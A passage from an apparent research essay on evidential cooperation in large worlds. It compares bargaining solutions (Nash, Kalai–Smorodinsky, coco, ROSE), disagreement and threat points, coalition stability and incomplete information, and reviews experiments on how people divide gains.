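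Agent 2 has no reason to use the harmful option, but its presence greatly increases the variance of agent 1's utility. If the six combinations of actions count equally, agent 1's standard deviation is about 5.3 and agent 2's is about 1.6. After normalisation, one unit for agent 2 counts as much as 3.4 units for agent 1. Agent 1 should then help agent 2, but agent 2 should not help in return, and the outcome is (−1, 3). Without the harmful option, the same method has both agents help each other. Variance normalisation thus violates independence of irrelevant alternatives as well as individual rationality. The Nash solution is (1, 2) with or without the harmful option.

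Both examples apply the method to a single game. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to calculate variances across all the decisions someone might face, partly because normalising each decision separately can lead to cycles, in which one should choose A over B, B over C and C over A. An agent that loses in one game might then gain in others, but equal variance still doesn't guarantee that every agent gains overall. This version also needs a probability for every set of options that might come up. MacAskill and colleagues assume a single set of probabilities, but distant agents would have to arrive at the same one independently, in addition to choosing the same method.

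### Choosing before knowing one's position

An agent that refuses (−1, 3) already knows that it is agent 1. Oesterheld argues that agents should be *updateless*, which means following the policy that looked best before they learned their circumstances. In his example, two agents each get to use a machine that produces either strawberry or vanilla cake with equal probability. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Each can keep the cake or send 20% more cake to the other.

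Suppose an agent can send itself one cake, which is worth 2 in its favourite flavour and 1 in the other.

| Policy | Utility of the agent whose favourite it is | Utility of the other agent | Each agent's expectation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both send cake to themselves | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both send cake to each other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both send cake to whoever prefers the flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

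Before the agents learn which flavour the machine makes, both prefer the last policy, which maximises the unweighted sum. Once they learn that it makes vanilla, the strawberry lover would do better with no compromise. If the agents then choose new weights that benefit them both, they get the second policy and lose some of the utility they could have expected. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit to the original weights.

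Treutlein answers that even updateless agents must expect to gain from a compromise, given their prior beliefs. Suppose both agents know from the start that strawberry has only a 20% chance. The strawberry lover then expects 0.88 from the last policy and 1.2 without a compromise, so it would refuse the policy before learning the flavour. Updateless reasoning can justify a loss in one situation only if gains in others make up for it.

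Agents who do expect to gain must also consider why others would commit. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post by Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises this worry (MSR is Oesterheld's original abbreviation for ECL). Someone who commits because she feels she will be on the winning side cannot expect those who lack that feeling to commit too. Gloor doubts that agents ever had a truly neutral starting point. Oesterheld thinks the weights would seldom change much in practice, because agents know so little about the decisions others face elsewhere.

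The argument from ignorance can also apply to the choice between bargaining solutions. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in Carol's position or Dan's and can measure both payoffs on one scale. It expects a payoff of 6 under the utilitarian solution, which gives Carol 12 and Dan nothing, and less under the other three solutions. If two such agents are fully correlated, each in effect chooses for both, so each might prefer to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

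But this depends on the scale. The last column of the table shows what happens if Dan's numbers triple and the agents apply the rules again.

| Solution | Average utility | Average if Dan's numbers triple |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6 | 8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Nash | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Egalitarian | 4 | 7.2 |

The utilitarian solution maximises the average, so it always has the highest one, but in the last column it picks Dan's favourite outcome instead of Carol's. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also swap order by average, although each still selects the same outcome. Someone who imagines being equally likely to have Carol's aims or Dan's therefore first needs to know how to compare their utilities.

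Agents who are unsure only of their circumstances do not have this problem. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two agents takes Carol's position and which takes Dan's, and each measures both payoffs in its own utility. If they choose terms before the toss, the policy that leads to (12, 0) gives each an expected utility of 6. The problem they face before the toss is symmetrical, and its Nash solution also gives each of them 6. Agents who do not yet know their circumstances thus have a reason to settle the terms early, but they can do so with a bargaining solution, without comparing utilities. They also have to keep to the terms after the toss, when one of them learns that it will get nothing.

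### Acting on a compromise nobody can compute

Humans cannot calculate the weights that would give every cooperator the same expected gain, because they would have to know which other agents exist, what those agents want and what each can do in its own situation. Gloor advises against trying to approximate these weights. He suggests *cooperation heuristics*, simple rules that would produce large gains if all cooperators followed them. One is to help other value systems when they benefit greatly and the helper gives up little, and to avoid harming them for a small gain. This rule is hard to get wrong, but it misses many possible gains.

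In his more ambitious procedure, people consider only value systems found on Earth, since they are best placed to help those they know. They weight each one by how many people interested in ECL hold it and how influential those people are, then adjust the weights for historical accidents that made some values unusually common. They find out what would help each value system, for instance by asking its supporters, and change or drop projects that harm others. They give extra weight to those who lose most from these changes. Each person then looks for work they are unusually well placed to do, and occasionally picks an unfamiliar value system at random to study.

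Gloor is particularly worried about *superrationalizing*, his word for following a different rule from the one you think you follow. People with popular aims may adopt the rule "support whatever benefits the most value systems" because it suits them and saves effort. People with unusual aims may see that this rule neglects them and take special care of minorities instead. Each group expects others to reason as it does, but has chosen its rule for reasons the other doesn't share.

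Trusting others to be more careful than oneself is a similar mistake. Suppose someone with unusual aims joins a popular project and assumes that distant agents will notice when they are in a good position to help her. If she never checks whether she is in a good position to help someone with equally unusual aims, she has little reason to expect others to check. Gloor tentatively concludes that projects that also serve one's own values are safer, though they produce smaller gains and do little for people whose aims few others share.

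One of Oesterheld's heuristics is to check for this kind of bias by asking whether cooperators with other values would plausibly make the same decision. He also suggests that cooperators stop working on issues where their values conflict and support is about equal on both sides. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that charities for and against gun control could each move the same amount of funding to a cause that both support.

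## When does the Nash solution fail to give one clear answer?

Agents who all adopt the Nash solution still have to settle on its inputs: what would happen without a compromise, which agents the compromise covers, and how to treat agents whose goals and resources they can only guess. Two agents who settle on different inputs will arrive at different terms.

### What happens without a compromise?

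Treutlein's default disagreement point is the Nash equilibrium, in which each agent pursues only its own goals if utilities are additively separable. Agents would also act this way if they saw no dependence between their choices, so the equilibrium is a natural reading of "no compromise" for agents who don't negotiate.

Nash used a different disagreement point in a 1953 paper. Each player first commits to an action that it will take if the two fail to agree. They then settle on the Nash solution, using the utilities that those two actions would produce, called the *threat point*, as the disagreement point. Both players know this in advance, so each commits to the action that gives it the best final terms, even if it would not want to carry that action out.

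Treutlein gives an example in which the two disagreement points lead to very different terms. Agent 1 chooses a row, agent 2 chooses a column, and agent 1's utility is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Agent 1 does better with Bottom whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2's best reply to Bottom is Middle. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (3, 3). If that is the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (4, 4), and each agent gains 1.

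Agent 2 gets more by threatening to choose Right. This lowers its own fallback from 3 to 2 but lowers agent 1's from 3 to −3. The relevant part of the frontier runs from (2, 5) to (4, 4). When the Nash solution lies between these two points, agent 2 gets 3 + d₂/2 − d₁/4, where d₁ and d₂ are the two fallback utilities. Agent 2 therefore gains from giving up one unit of its own fallback if doing so lowers agent 1's by more than two units, and here it lowers agent 1's by six. Agent 1 has no useful response, because switching to Top would lower its own fallback to −4 and leave agent 2's at 2.

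The threat point is thus (−3, 2), and the Nash solution with that disagreement point is (2.5, 4.75). This gives Agent 1 less than the 3 it would get in equilibrium without any compromise. (Treutlein prints the solution as (5.5, 2.75), but those figures are the gains over the threat point.) Both (4, 4) and (2.5, 4.75) are individually rational relative to their own disagreement points, so individual rationality can't be used to choose between them.

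Dependency equilibrium does not distinguish between them either, because Treutlein proves that the threat-based solution also qualifies as one. It qualifies as long as agent 1 believes that agent 2 would choose Right if agent 1 departed from the terms. Dependency equilibrium therefore allows some outcomes that leave an agent worse off than the Nash equilibrium does.

There are good reasons to keep threats out of ECL. Nash's model assumes that players can commit to actions they would not want to carry out, which humans often cannot do credibly. Treutlein also thinks that rational agents should not give in to coercion, and he expects threats to matter even less among agents who cannot send any. But he does not dismiss threats completely, because agents in ECL do not bargain either, and he thinks they can still learn something from bargaining theory about what to expect of one another.

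When agents can only help each other or withhold help, the threat point and the equilibrium coincide, so the choice between them often makes no difference. The worst Alice can do to Bob is spend nothing on him, which she does in equilibrium anyway, and the same is true of Bob.

The equilibrium and the threat point can give different Nash solutions when one agent can harm the other. In an earlier example, two agents could help each other, and agent 2 could also give up 1 to make agent 1 lose 10. With the equilibrium as the disagreement point, the Nash solution was (1, 2). But if agent 2 can use the harmful option as its fallback, the disagreement point becomes the threat point (−10, −1), and the Nash solution moves to (−1, 3). Variance normalisation selected this same outcome, and agent 1 would again do better by keeping to itself. An option that nobody will use can therefore still change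 the Nash solution by changing the disagreement point.

### Can a rule ignore threats?

Nash supported the threat point with two new axioms. One requires that a player never benefit from losing some of its strategies. The other requires that it always be possible to limit both players to one strategy each without making player 1 better off, and likewise for player 2.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, offers a counterexample to the first axiom. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a wheel gives that car's driver an extra option but leaves the driver worse off, because the opponent can now demand that they take turns swerving.

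Diffractor's target is the *coco* ("cooperative–competitive") *value*, which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced in 2013. It applies to games between two players who measure their payoffs in money and can pay each other. It splits each game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so their interests are directly opposed. A player's coco value is the best result of the cooperative part plus the result that the player can guarantee itself in the competitive part.

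Suppose the payoffs in Treutlein's game are in dollars. The largest total payoff is $8, so the cooperative part gives each player $4. In the competitive part, agent 1 chooses Bottom and agent 2 chooses Right, which gives agent 2 $5 more than agent 1. Half of that difference, $2.50, is subtracted from agent 1's share and added to agent 2's, so the coco value is (1.5, 6.5). To reach it, the agents would choose Top and Left, and agent 1 would then pay agent 2 $2.50.

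The coco value rewards threats. Diffractor points out that if a player acquires an option that costs it nothing and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for leaving the option unused. This gives everyone a reason to invent more harmful threats. Still, the coco value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of attractive axioms. One of them, which Nash also used, is that extra actions never hurt the player who has them. Diffractor concludes that we should give up this axiom.

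Diffractor first tries to fix this by requiring the fallback to be a correlated equilibrium, so that each player would be willing to carry out its part if the two failed to agree. The only correlated equilibrium in Treutlein's game is (3, 3). The players then share the extra $2 equally and get $4 each, so the threat to choose Right has no effect. But many games have more than one correlated equilibrium. In Chicken, either driver could be the one who swerves, or they could toss a coin to decide, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among these fallbacks. With more than two players, one must also decide whether those outside a group act as a team or separately.

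One commenter on the post objects that harsh fallbacks may be rational. An agent that can choose any policy should choose the one that gets it the most, and a policy of harsh fallbacks may do that because others give way. The commenter suggests using what really happens when bargaining fails as the fallback, but adds that nobody observes the conflicts that an agreement prevented. Distant agents have even less evidence, because they have no negotiations that could fail.

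Diffractor went further in 2022 with the *ROSE value*, which Treutlein recommends for future study of ECL. ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players who can pay each other, a coin toss decides who moves first:

- The first mover commits to an action and assumes that the other will reply in its own interest. It then pays the other just enough to choose the reply with the largest total instead, and keeps what is left.
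- The second mover guarantees the first mover that amount, proposes the plan with the largest total in the whole game, and keeps the remainder.

A player's ROSE value is the average of what it gets when it moves first and when it moves second. Suppose agent 1 moves first in Treutlein's game and commits to Bottom. Without a payment, agent 2 would reply with Middle and get $3. The reply with the largest total is Left, which gives agent 1 $5 and agent 2 $2, so agent 1 pays agent 2 $1 and keeps $4. Agent 2 then proposes Top and Left, for a total of $8. Agent 1 still gets $4, and agent 2 gets the other $4. If agent 2 moves first, it commits to Middle, and the same steps lead to $4 each.

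Committing to Right would not help agent 2. Agent 1 would then accept very little, but the total would be so low that agent 2 could keep only $2. This kind of threat reduces the surplus by as much as it saves in payments, so the ROSE value stays at (4, 4).

In exchange, Diffractor gives up the axiom that extra actions never hurt a player, except for the player who moves first. The protection is also incomplete, because a player can still gain from an action that spoils every reply except the one it wants, although the gain no longer grows with the damage the player can threaten. In larger groups, the calculation must cover every order in which the players could move. If the players cannot pay each other, they need an imaginary exchange rate between their utilities, and there may be several ROSE outcomes.

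Distant agents are much less likely to converge on a procedure this long than on "maximise the product of the gains". The equilibrium is a better candidate for the disagreement point because "what each would do for itself" is short and doesn't require working out a game of threats. So having to choose a disagreement point only slightly weakens the claim that the Nash solution is simple, as long as cooperating doesn't change what agents can expect outside the compromise.

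### When some agents would do better on their own

Even when a compromise benefits everyone, some agents may gain more from a compromise among fewer of them. Game theorists define the *core* as the set of outcomes that no subgroup could improve on for all its members by acting alone. What a subgroup can achieve depends on how everyone else responds. In the most cautious version of the definition, a subgroup counts only what it can guarantee whatever the others do.

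Here, agents would leave with their own resources and make a separate compromise, whereas under multilateral stability they leave with the utility that the original compromise gave them.

Treutlein shows with a three-agent example that the Nash solution can fail to give one clear answer. Each agent has up to three options, and each option contributes a certain amount to each agent's utility.

| | Serve itself | Help the first two agents | Help all three agents |
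|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Agent 2** | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Agent 3** | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | – |

If each agent serves itself, each gets 3. This outcome is both the equilibrium and the threat point. If agents 1 and 2 instead help all three with probability t and otherwise help only each other, while agent 3 serves itself, the utilities are (5 − t, 5 − t, 3 + 4t). The product of the gains over the threat point is (2 − t)² × 4t, which is largest at t = 2/3, so the Nash solution gives about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67).

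Agent 3 gains twice as much as either of the others although it does nothing for them. If agents 1 and 2 ignored agent 3 and helped only each other, they would get 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem, since it gives agents 1 and 2 at most 4.5 each.

This game has stable outcomes, and (5, 5, 3) is the only one that treats agents 1 and 2 alike. Each of them needs at least 5 and agent 3 needs at least 3, and no other combination of contributions can provide this. The compromise then leaves agent 3 out. Unequal weights would not fix the Nash solution, because as long as agents 1 and 2 have equal weights, it selects (5, 5, 3) only if agent 3's weight is zero.

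Agents in ECL cannot walk out of a negotiation, but they can choose whom to help. Treutlein thinks that some would prefer a smaller compromise if it offered them more, and that everyone would then have the difficult task of working out which groups will form. An evidential reasoner has some reason not to drop partners who give little in return, because if it does, similar agents elsewhere are probably doing the same, and some who are better placed may drop it. This reason is weak for an agent that expects to be a valuable partner almost everywhere.

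A different rule could reward contributions directly. *Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022), which discusses how two traders should split their gains, suggests in a footnote that scattered agents might all settle on the *Shapley value* as the obvious definition of fairness. Suppose the agents join the group one at a time and each receives whatever it adds to the group's total. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible joining orders.

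Suppose the utilities in the example are dollars, and that agents outside a group serve themselves. Each agent can make $3 alone. Agents 1 and 2 can make $10 together, agent 3 can make $7 with either of them, and all three can make $15. Agent 3 adds $3 if it joins first, $4 if it joins second and $5 if it joins last, so its Shapley value is the average, $4. The other two get $5.50 each. They would not gain by leaving together, since they would make $10 instead of $11. To reach this division, agents 1 and 2 would help everyone, which gives payoffs of (4, 4, 7), and agent 3 would pay each of them $1.50.

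Distant agents cannot make such payments, and without money they have no common unit for adding up the totals. The Shapley value also requires knowing what every subgroup could achieve, which depends on how agents outside the subgroup respond. Udell's suggestion is therefore more convincing for traders who share a currency than for agents in ECL.

### When cooperation hurts outsiders

In the last example, agent 3 loses nothing if the others leave it out, but in another of Treutlein's examples it loses most of what it had.

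| | Serve itself | Help the first two agents | Help all three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| **Agent 2** | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| **Agent 3** | 0, 0, 5 | – | – |

In equilibrium, each agent acts only for itself and the utilities are (5, 5, 15). Agent 3 does well because it benefits from what the other two do for themselves. But agents 1 and 2 share an aim that is worthless to agent 3. If they pursue it together, they get 8 each and agent 3 falls to 5. With the equilibrium as the disagreement point, the Nash solution has agents 1 and 2 help everyone, which gives (6, 6, 17). These two would therefore rather cooperate only with each other.

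No stable outcome in this game gives every agent at least its equilibrium utility. To stop agents 1 and 2 from leaving, at least one of them must get 8. The other needs at least 5 to match the equilibrium, so together they need 13. But if agent 3 gets its equilibrium utility of 15, agents 1 and 2 can get at most about 12.67 between them.

Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using the equilibrium as the disagreement point. The equilibrium was attractive because it has a short description, "everyone serves only itself", but that description assumes that nobody cooperates. Agent 3 has no reason to expect this if agents 1 and 2 can do better as a pair, so its realistic alternative to a compromise among all three is 5, not 15.

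Building on a 1967 theorem by Herbert Scarf, Treutlein proves that when utilities are additively separable, the core always contains at least one outcome, so some stable outcome exists. In his version of the core, outsiders can form their own groups and choose any compromise that is Pareto optimal for the group, but they cannot harm others merely to punish them. In the example above, (8, 8, 5) is stable.

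This result leads him to an alternative disagreement point. Each agent gets the most it can produce for itself, plus the least that each of the others would contribute to it under any Pareto-optimal compromise in any group. Agent 3 produces 5 for itself and may get nothing from the other two, since they could form a pair. The new disagreement point is therefore (5, 5, 5) instead of (5, 5, 15).

This does not make the Nash solution stable in either of Treutlein's examples, although he presents it as a way to get a stable bargaining solution. With (5, 5, 5) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution moves to (7, 7, 11), and agents 1 and 2 still prefer the 8 each that they can get as a pair. In the earlier example, the new disagreement point is (3, 3, 3), the same as before, so the Nash solution does not change. His theorem implies only that some stable outcome gives everyone at least as much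 as the new disagreement point, and the Nash solution need not be that outcome.

He also mentions that the Nash solution is sure to be stable if the disagreement point is in the core. But the whole group counts as one of the subgroups, so no feasible outcome is better for everyone than an outcome in the core. There would be almost nothing left to divide with the Nash solution, and the real choice would be which point in the core to select.

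Subgroups are therefore a more serious problem for a focal rule than threats are. Agents could agree to include everyone, even if some would do better in a subgroup. This keeps the rule short but relies on those agents to stay. Or they could require an outcome that no subgroup would gain by leaving, but then they need a theory of how outsiders respond and a way to choose among the stable outcomes. Nobody has proposed a version of the second approach nearly as simple as Nash's solution.

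### How many value systems should a compromise include?

Even agents who would be welcome in a compromise may not be worth including. Gloor rejects the idea that a compromise should cover as many value systems as possible. A new participant offers a share of its attention and asks for a share of everyone else's, but it does not bring other agents over to one's own priorities. Finding one's comparative advantage among three hundred value systems also takes far more time than finding it among three.

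The number of participants does not determine how much each gains. According to Gloor, gains come from priorities that several value systems share and from differences in what each agent is good at. Participants should include those they expect to gain a lot from, who will often be people they already know. If participants follow this policy, distant civilisations with quite different values will presumably also cooperate mainly with the value systems they know.

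Gloor thinks including everyone would be best only for agents with unlimited computing power, who could find the best way to help each value system in every situation. If ECL works, one's decisions influence vastly more agents, but one also has to consider more value systems in return. This weakens the argument that the wider influence is a reason to take ECL seriously.

This reason for forming smaller groups differs from the one that leads to the core. Agents 1 and 2 leave out agent 3 because it contributes little, while Gloor would leave out value systems that take a lot of effort to understand, even if they could contribute a great deal. The groups he describes also overlap. Four value systems might work together on one priority and four others on a second, while members of both groups work together on a third.

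The Nash solution doesn't specify which gains to multiply when an agent belongs to several groups. One could apply it separately within each group, but an agent would then need a rule for dividing its resources among the groups. The advice to cooperate with those one knows best is simple enough to be focal, but it only determines whom to help, not the terms of cooperation.

### Bargaining with agents one can only guess at

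So far, the agents have known one another's aims and means. Real participants in ECL know almost nothing about each other, so Treutlein gives every player a *type*, which specifies what it values and what it can do. Players know their own type and have beliefs about everyone else's. If there are n players, the expected utility of a player of type t is

xₜₜ + (n − 1) Σ p(t′ | t) xₜ′ₜ,

where the sum runs over all types t′. Here p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to another player's having type t′, and xₜ′ₜ is what a player of type t′ produces for a player of type t. The first term is what the player does for itself. When n is large, it hardly matters compared with what all the others do.

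The compromise is now between types instead of individuals. The Nash solution maximises the product of the types' expected gains, each raised to the power of that type's weight. In 1972, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten worked out axioms for two players with incomplete information. They derived a weight equal to the type's prior probability, which is how likely a player is to have that type before anyone learns their own.

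These weights ensure that the solution doesn't depend on how we label types. Suppose we split a type with probability 1/2 into two types that have probability 1/4 each and the same preferences and options. The original type contributes its gain to the power 1/2 to the product. Each new type contributes the same gain to the power 1/4, and multiplying these two factors gives the original one. If all types had equal weight, the split would increase the combined influence of the two new types. Treutlein adds that more common types can expect to occupy more universes, so it seems fair to give them more weight.

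The choice of weights can matter a good deal. In one of Treutlein's examples, three quarters of all players have type 1, one quarter have type 2, and everyone has the same beliefs about the others. Each player can produce any pair of utilities whose squares sum to 1, so returns diminish. The table shows what each type can expect from an average player. Treutlein calculates the solution with prior weights, and the one with equal weights follows from the same set-up.

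| | Type 1 (common) | Type 2 (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Nash solution, weights 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Nash solution, equal weights | 0.88 | 0.48 |

Equal weights raise the rare type's gain from 0.14 to 0.23 and lower the common type's from 0.17 to 0.13. Anonymity seemed to rule out any choice of weights when players were individuals with equal standing, but it doesn't settle whether types should count equally or in proportion to their numbers.

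However, a mismatch over weights may do little harm. If type 1 used the prior weights and type 2 used equal weights, they would get about 0.91 and 0.41. Both would still gain substantially, and the result would fall only about 0.1% short of the frontier.

The prior is a harder problem. Treutlein assumes that all players start from the same prior, and he says that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains or break the analysis completely. Distant agents would have to agree on a list of possible value systems and on how common each is, although each agent has seen only its own part of the universe. The rule "maximise the weighted product" is still short, but the agents no longer share the facts they need to apply it.

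### How doubt about others shrinks the gains

In the last example, both types had the same beliefs about who else exists. An agent may instead take its own values as evidence that others share them. Treutlein examines two types in symmetrical positions. Each type thinks another player is of the other type with probability q and of its own type with probability 1 − q. At q = 1/2, each thinks the two types are equally common. At q = 0, each believes everyone shares its aims, so no trade is possible.

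With square-root returns, the gains fall roughly with the square of q when q is small, which Stuart Armstrong called a "double decrease". An agent that thinks it is less likely to meet the other type values that type's help less. Both types therefore give less help, so each also has less to receive. At the Nash solution, each player devotes a fraction q²/(q² + (1 − q)²) of its resources to the other type. This is half at q = 1/2, but only 10% at q = 1/4 and about 1% at q = 1/10.

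The decrease is slower when returns are logarithmic, because they then diminish so quickly that even a small share of someone's resources can be worth a great deal to another value system. The table shows the gain from cooperating as a percentage of what each type would expect without it, calculated from Treutlein's formulas, in which r is the amount of resources.

| Belief in the other type (q) | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, r = 100 | Logarithmic, r = 1 billion |
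|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.3% |

Halving q from 10% to 5% cuts the gain to less than a quarter of its previous size with square-root returns, but only to a little under half with logarithmic returns and a billion units. Treutlein links the logarithmic case to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which everyone cares far more about obtaining the gains from cooperation at all than about getting a larger share of them. Agents in that position need not worry much about whether others use exactly the same weights. With square-root returns and a q of 10%, the whole gain is only 0.6%, so even a small mistake about the terms could eliminate it.

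Doubts about whether others cooperate have a similar effect. Treutlein shows that, in a simple version of his model, believing that few members of a type reason as ECL requires is equivalent to giving that type a lower probability. He also notes that agents may find it easier to believe that others reason as they do if those others share their values. This would lower q in practice. The agents whose choices are the best evidence about one another would then often want the same things already and have little to trade.

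## Do bargainers in experiments settle on these solutions?

Treutlein expects similar agents to adopt the same rule mainly because he finds this psychologically plausible. Experiments can help test this expectation by showing whether similar people reason their way to the same answer. They can also show whether the terms people reach match a bargaining solution.

### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In 1983 Hofstadter wrote to friends he considered very bright, and about equally so. He told them not to consult anyone and asked them to give a short reason for their answers. He expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator earned $15. If all had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

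Even the cooperators whose reasons he quotes did not use his argument. The philosopher Dan Dennett said he would feel better about a smaller sum earned by cooperating, Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Several defectors independently gave the causal argument. Sidney Nagel, for instance, said that his choice would not affect anybody else's. These people did reason alike to some extent, but they mostly shared the argument for defecting.

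Scott Buresh came closest to treating himself as evidence about the others. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much, and defected. He treated his estimate as fixed and did not revise it in light of his own final choice.

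One round with twenty friends is weak evidence, and Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed that everybody would rely on reasoning alone. But his friends had only two options. They might have diverged more if they had also needed to choose terms.

Doubt about other people's reasoning is a further problem. Bob Wolf, a mathematician who argued for defecting, invented a game in which twenty people can each press a button for a certain $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Wolf said he would press even if the others were all logicians. Refraining pays more on average only if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10%. If they decide independently, each must be at least about 89% likely to refrain. Hofstadter describes how a slight doubt can grow, because a player who wavers can infer that the others are probably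 wavering too.

### Splitting a dollar

In *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974), Nydegger and Owen tested Nash's axioms on thirty pairs of male undergraduates. Each pair sat at a table and talked until they agreed how to divide some money. If they failed to agree, neither got any. Each of the three conditions had ten pairs.

| Condition | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | What all ten pairs chose |
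|---|---|---|---|
| Divide $1 | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ |
| Divide $1, but player 1 may get at most 60¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 37.5¢, 62.5¢ | 50¢, 50¢ |
| Divide 60 chips, worth 2¢ each to player 1 and 1¢ each to player 2 | 60¢, 30¢ | 60¢, 30¢ | 40¢, 40¢ |

The chips test scale invariance. If money stands for utility, the third problem is the first one with player 1's numbers multiplied by 1.2 and player 2's by 0.6. Scale invariance therefore requires 30 chips each. The pairs instead gave 20 chips to player 1 and 40 to player 2, so that both earned the same amount.

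Nydegger and Owen interpret the second condition as support for independence of irrelevant alternatives over the Kalai–Smorodinsky model. The result contradicts the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but is compatible with individual monotonicity, because Player 1 gets 50¢ with or without the limit and so does not lose when the feasible set grows. Equal division of money satisfies both disputed axioms, as the egalitarian solution does, and fits all three conditions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which of the two axioms people prefer. It does show that thirty pairs of strangers can all reach the same kind of division, at least when they can talk.

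### What players know about each other's prizes

A second dollar may be worth less to someone than the first, so amounts of money are not utilities. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe an experiment from 1979 that avoids this problem. Two players divide 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Setting a player's utility at 0 for no prize and 1 for the prize makes expected utility equal to the chance of winning, whatever the prize is worth. Changing the size of a prize then only rescales that player's utility, and the Nash solution gives each player 50 tickets in every game.

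The players communicated anonymously by computer. In eleven pairs, both players knew both prizes, while in eight pairs each knew only their own. The table shows how many more tickets player 1 received than player 2, on average.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Limit on player 2's tickets | Both know both prizes | Each knows only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
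| $1.25 and $3.75 | none | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When players knew that one prize was three times the other, they gave more tickets to the player with the smaller prize, but the difference was less than the 50 tickets needed to equalise expected winnings. Isoni and colleagues report that in later work by Roth and Murnighan (1982), agreements stayed near 50 tickets each if the player with the smaller prize did not know both prizes, and otherwise moved towards equal expected winnings.

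The last column seems to show people obeying scale invariance when they cannot compare prizes. Roth and Malouf suspected that these players were simply dividing the tickets equally, and ran 184 new games with chips to find out. In half of them, each chip given to player 2 meant two fewer for player 1. Player 1 could get up to 150 chips, and player 2 could get up to 75 when there was no further limit. In the game without that limit, any rule that satisfies scale invariance, symmetry and Pareto optimality must give them 75 and 37.5 chips, half of each player's maximum.

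Players who knew only the value of their own chips usually took 50 each. Player 1's average lead in these games was between 2 and 7 chips, far below 37.5. So with the money hidden, players divided the chips, which both could see, equally rather than by a scale-invariant rule.

Bargainers were less willing to waste gains for the sake of equality. Roth and Malouf also report two games with equal prizes in which an efficient agreement had to be unequal. In one, player 1 could get up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, and neither player's tickets reduced the number available to the other. Seventeen of nineteen pairs chose 60 and 30, and only one chose 30 each. In the other, they could share up to 90 tickets, but player 2 could have at most 40. Ten pairs chose 50 and 40, one chose 40 each, four chose other divisions and four failed to agree.

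Roth and Malouf take this as support for a rule that divides as equally as it can without waste. But the Nash solution also gives 60 and 30 in the first game and 50 and 40 in the second. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 60 and 30 in the first game too, but about 62 and 28 in the second. When both players measure their payoffs on the same visible scale, the equality rule and the Nash solution can be hard to tell apart.

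### When equality costs one side money

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested a wider range of problems, with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, which laid eggs that the participants sold for real money. They could chat and exchange proposals freely, and a calculator showed both players' earnings from any division. The problem had twelve versions, which differed in how many eggs each player's hens laid, how heavily a farm was taxed and what each player would keep without an agreement. Participants changed partners after every round.

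The results supported Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence and monotonicity, but not scale invariance. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both predicted the agreements poorly. Equal division was the most common agreement. The findings were similar in the two cities.

Many pairs even violated individual rationality, at least when measured in money. Suppose two people can share 100, and without an agreement one would get 60 and the other nothing. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give 80 and 20, because they divide the extra 40 equally. Equal division gives each person 50, which is 10 less than the first person would get without an agreement. In five of the twelve versions, equal division gave the stronger player less than the fallback payment, yet a significant fraction of pairs still chose it. They did so when it cost the stronger player up to 44% of that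 payment, but rarely when it cost 62% or more.

The "deal-me-out" rule came closest to the agreements on average. It picks the individually rational outcome closest to equal division, which is 60 and 40 in the example above. Under this rule, what a player could get alone sets only a minimum, whereas the Nash solution measures gains from that amount. This suggests that people may care less about the exact disagreement point than bargaining theory assumes.

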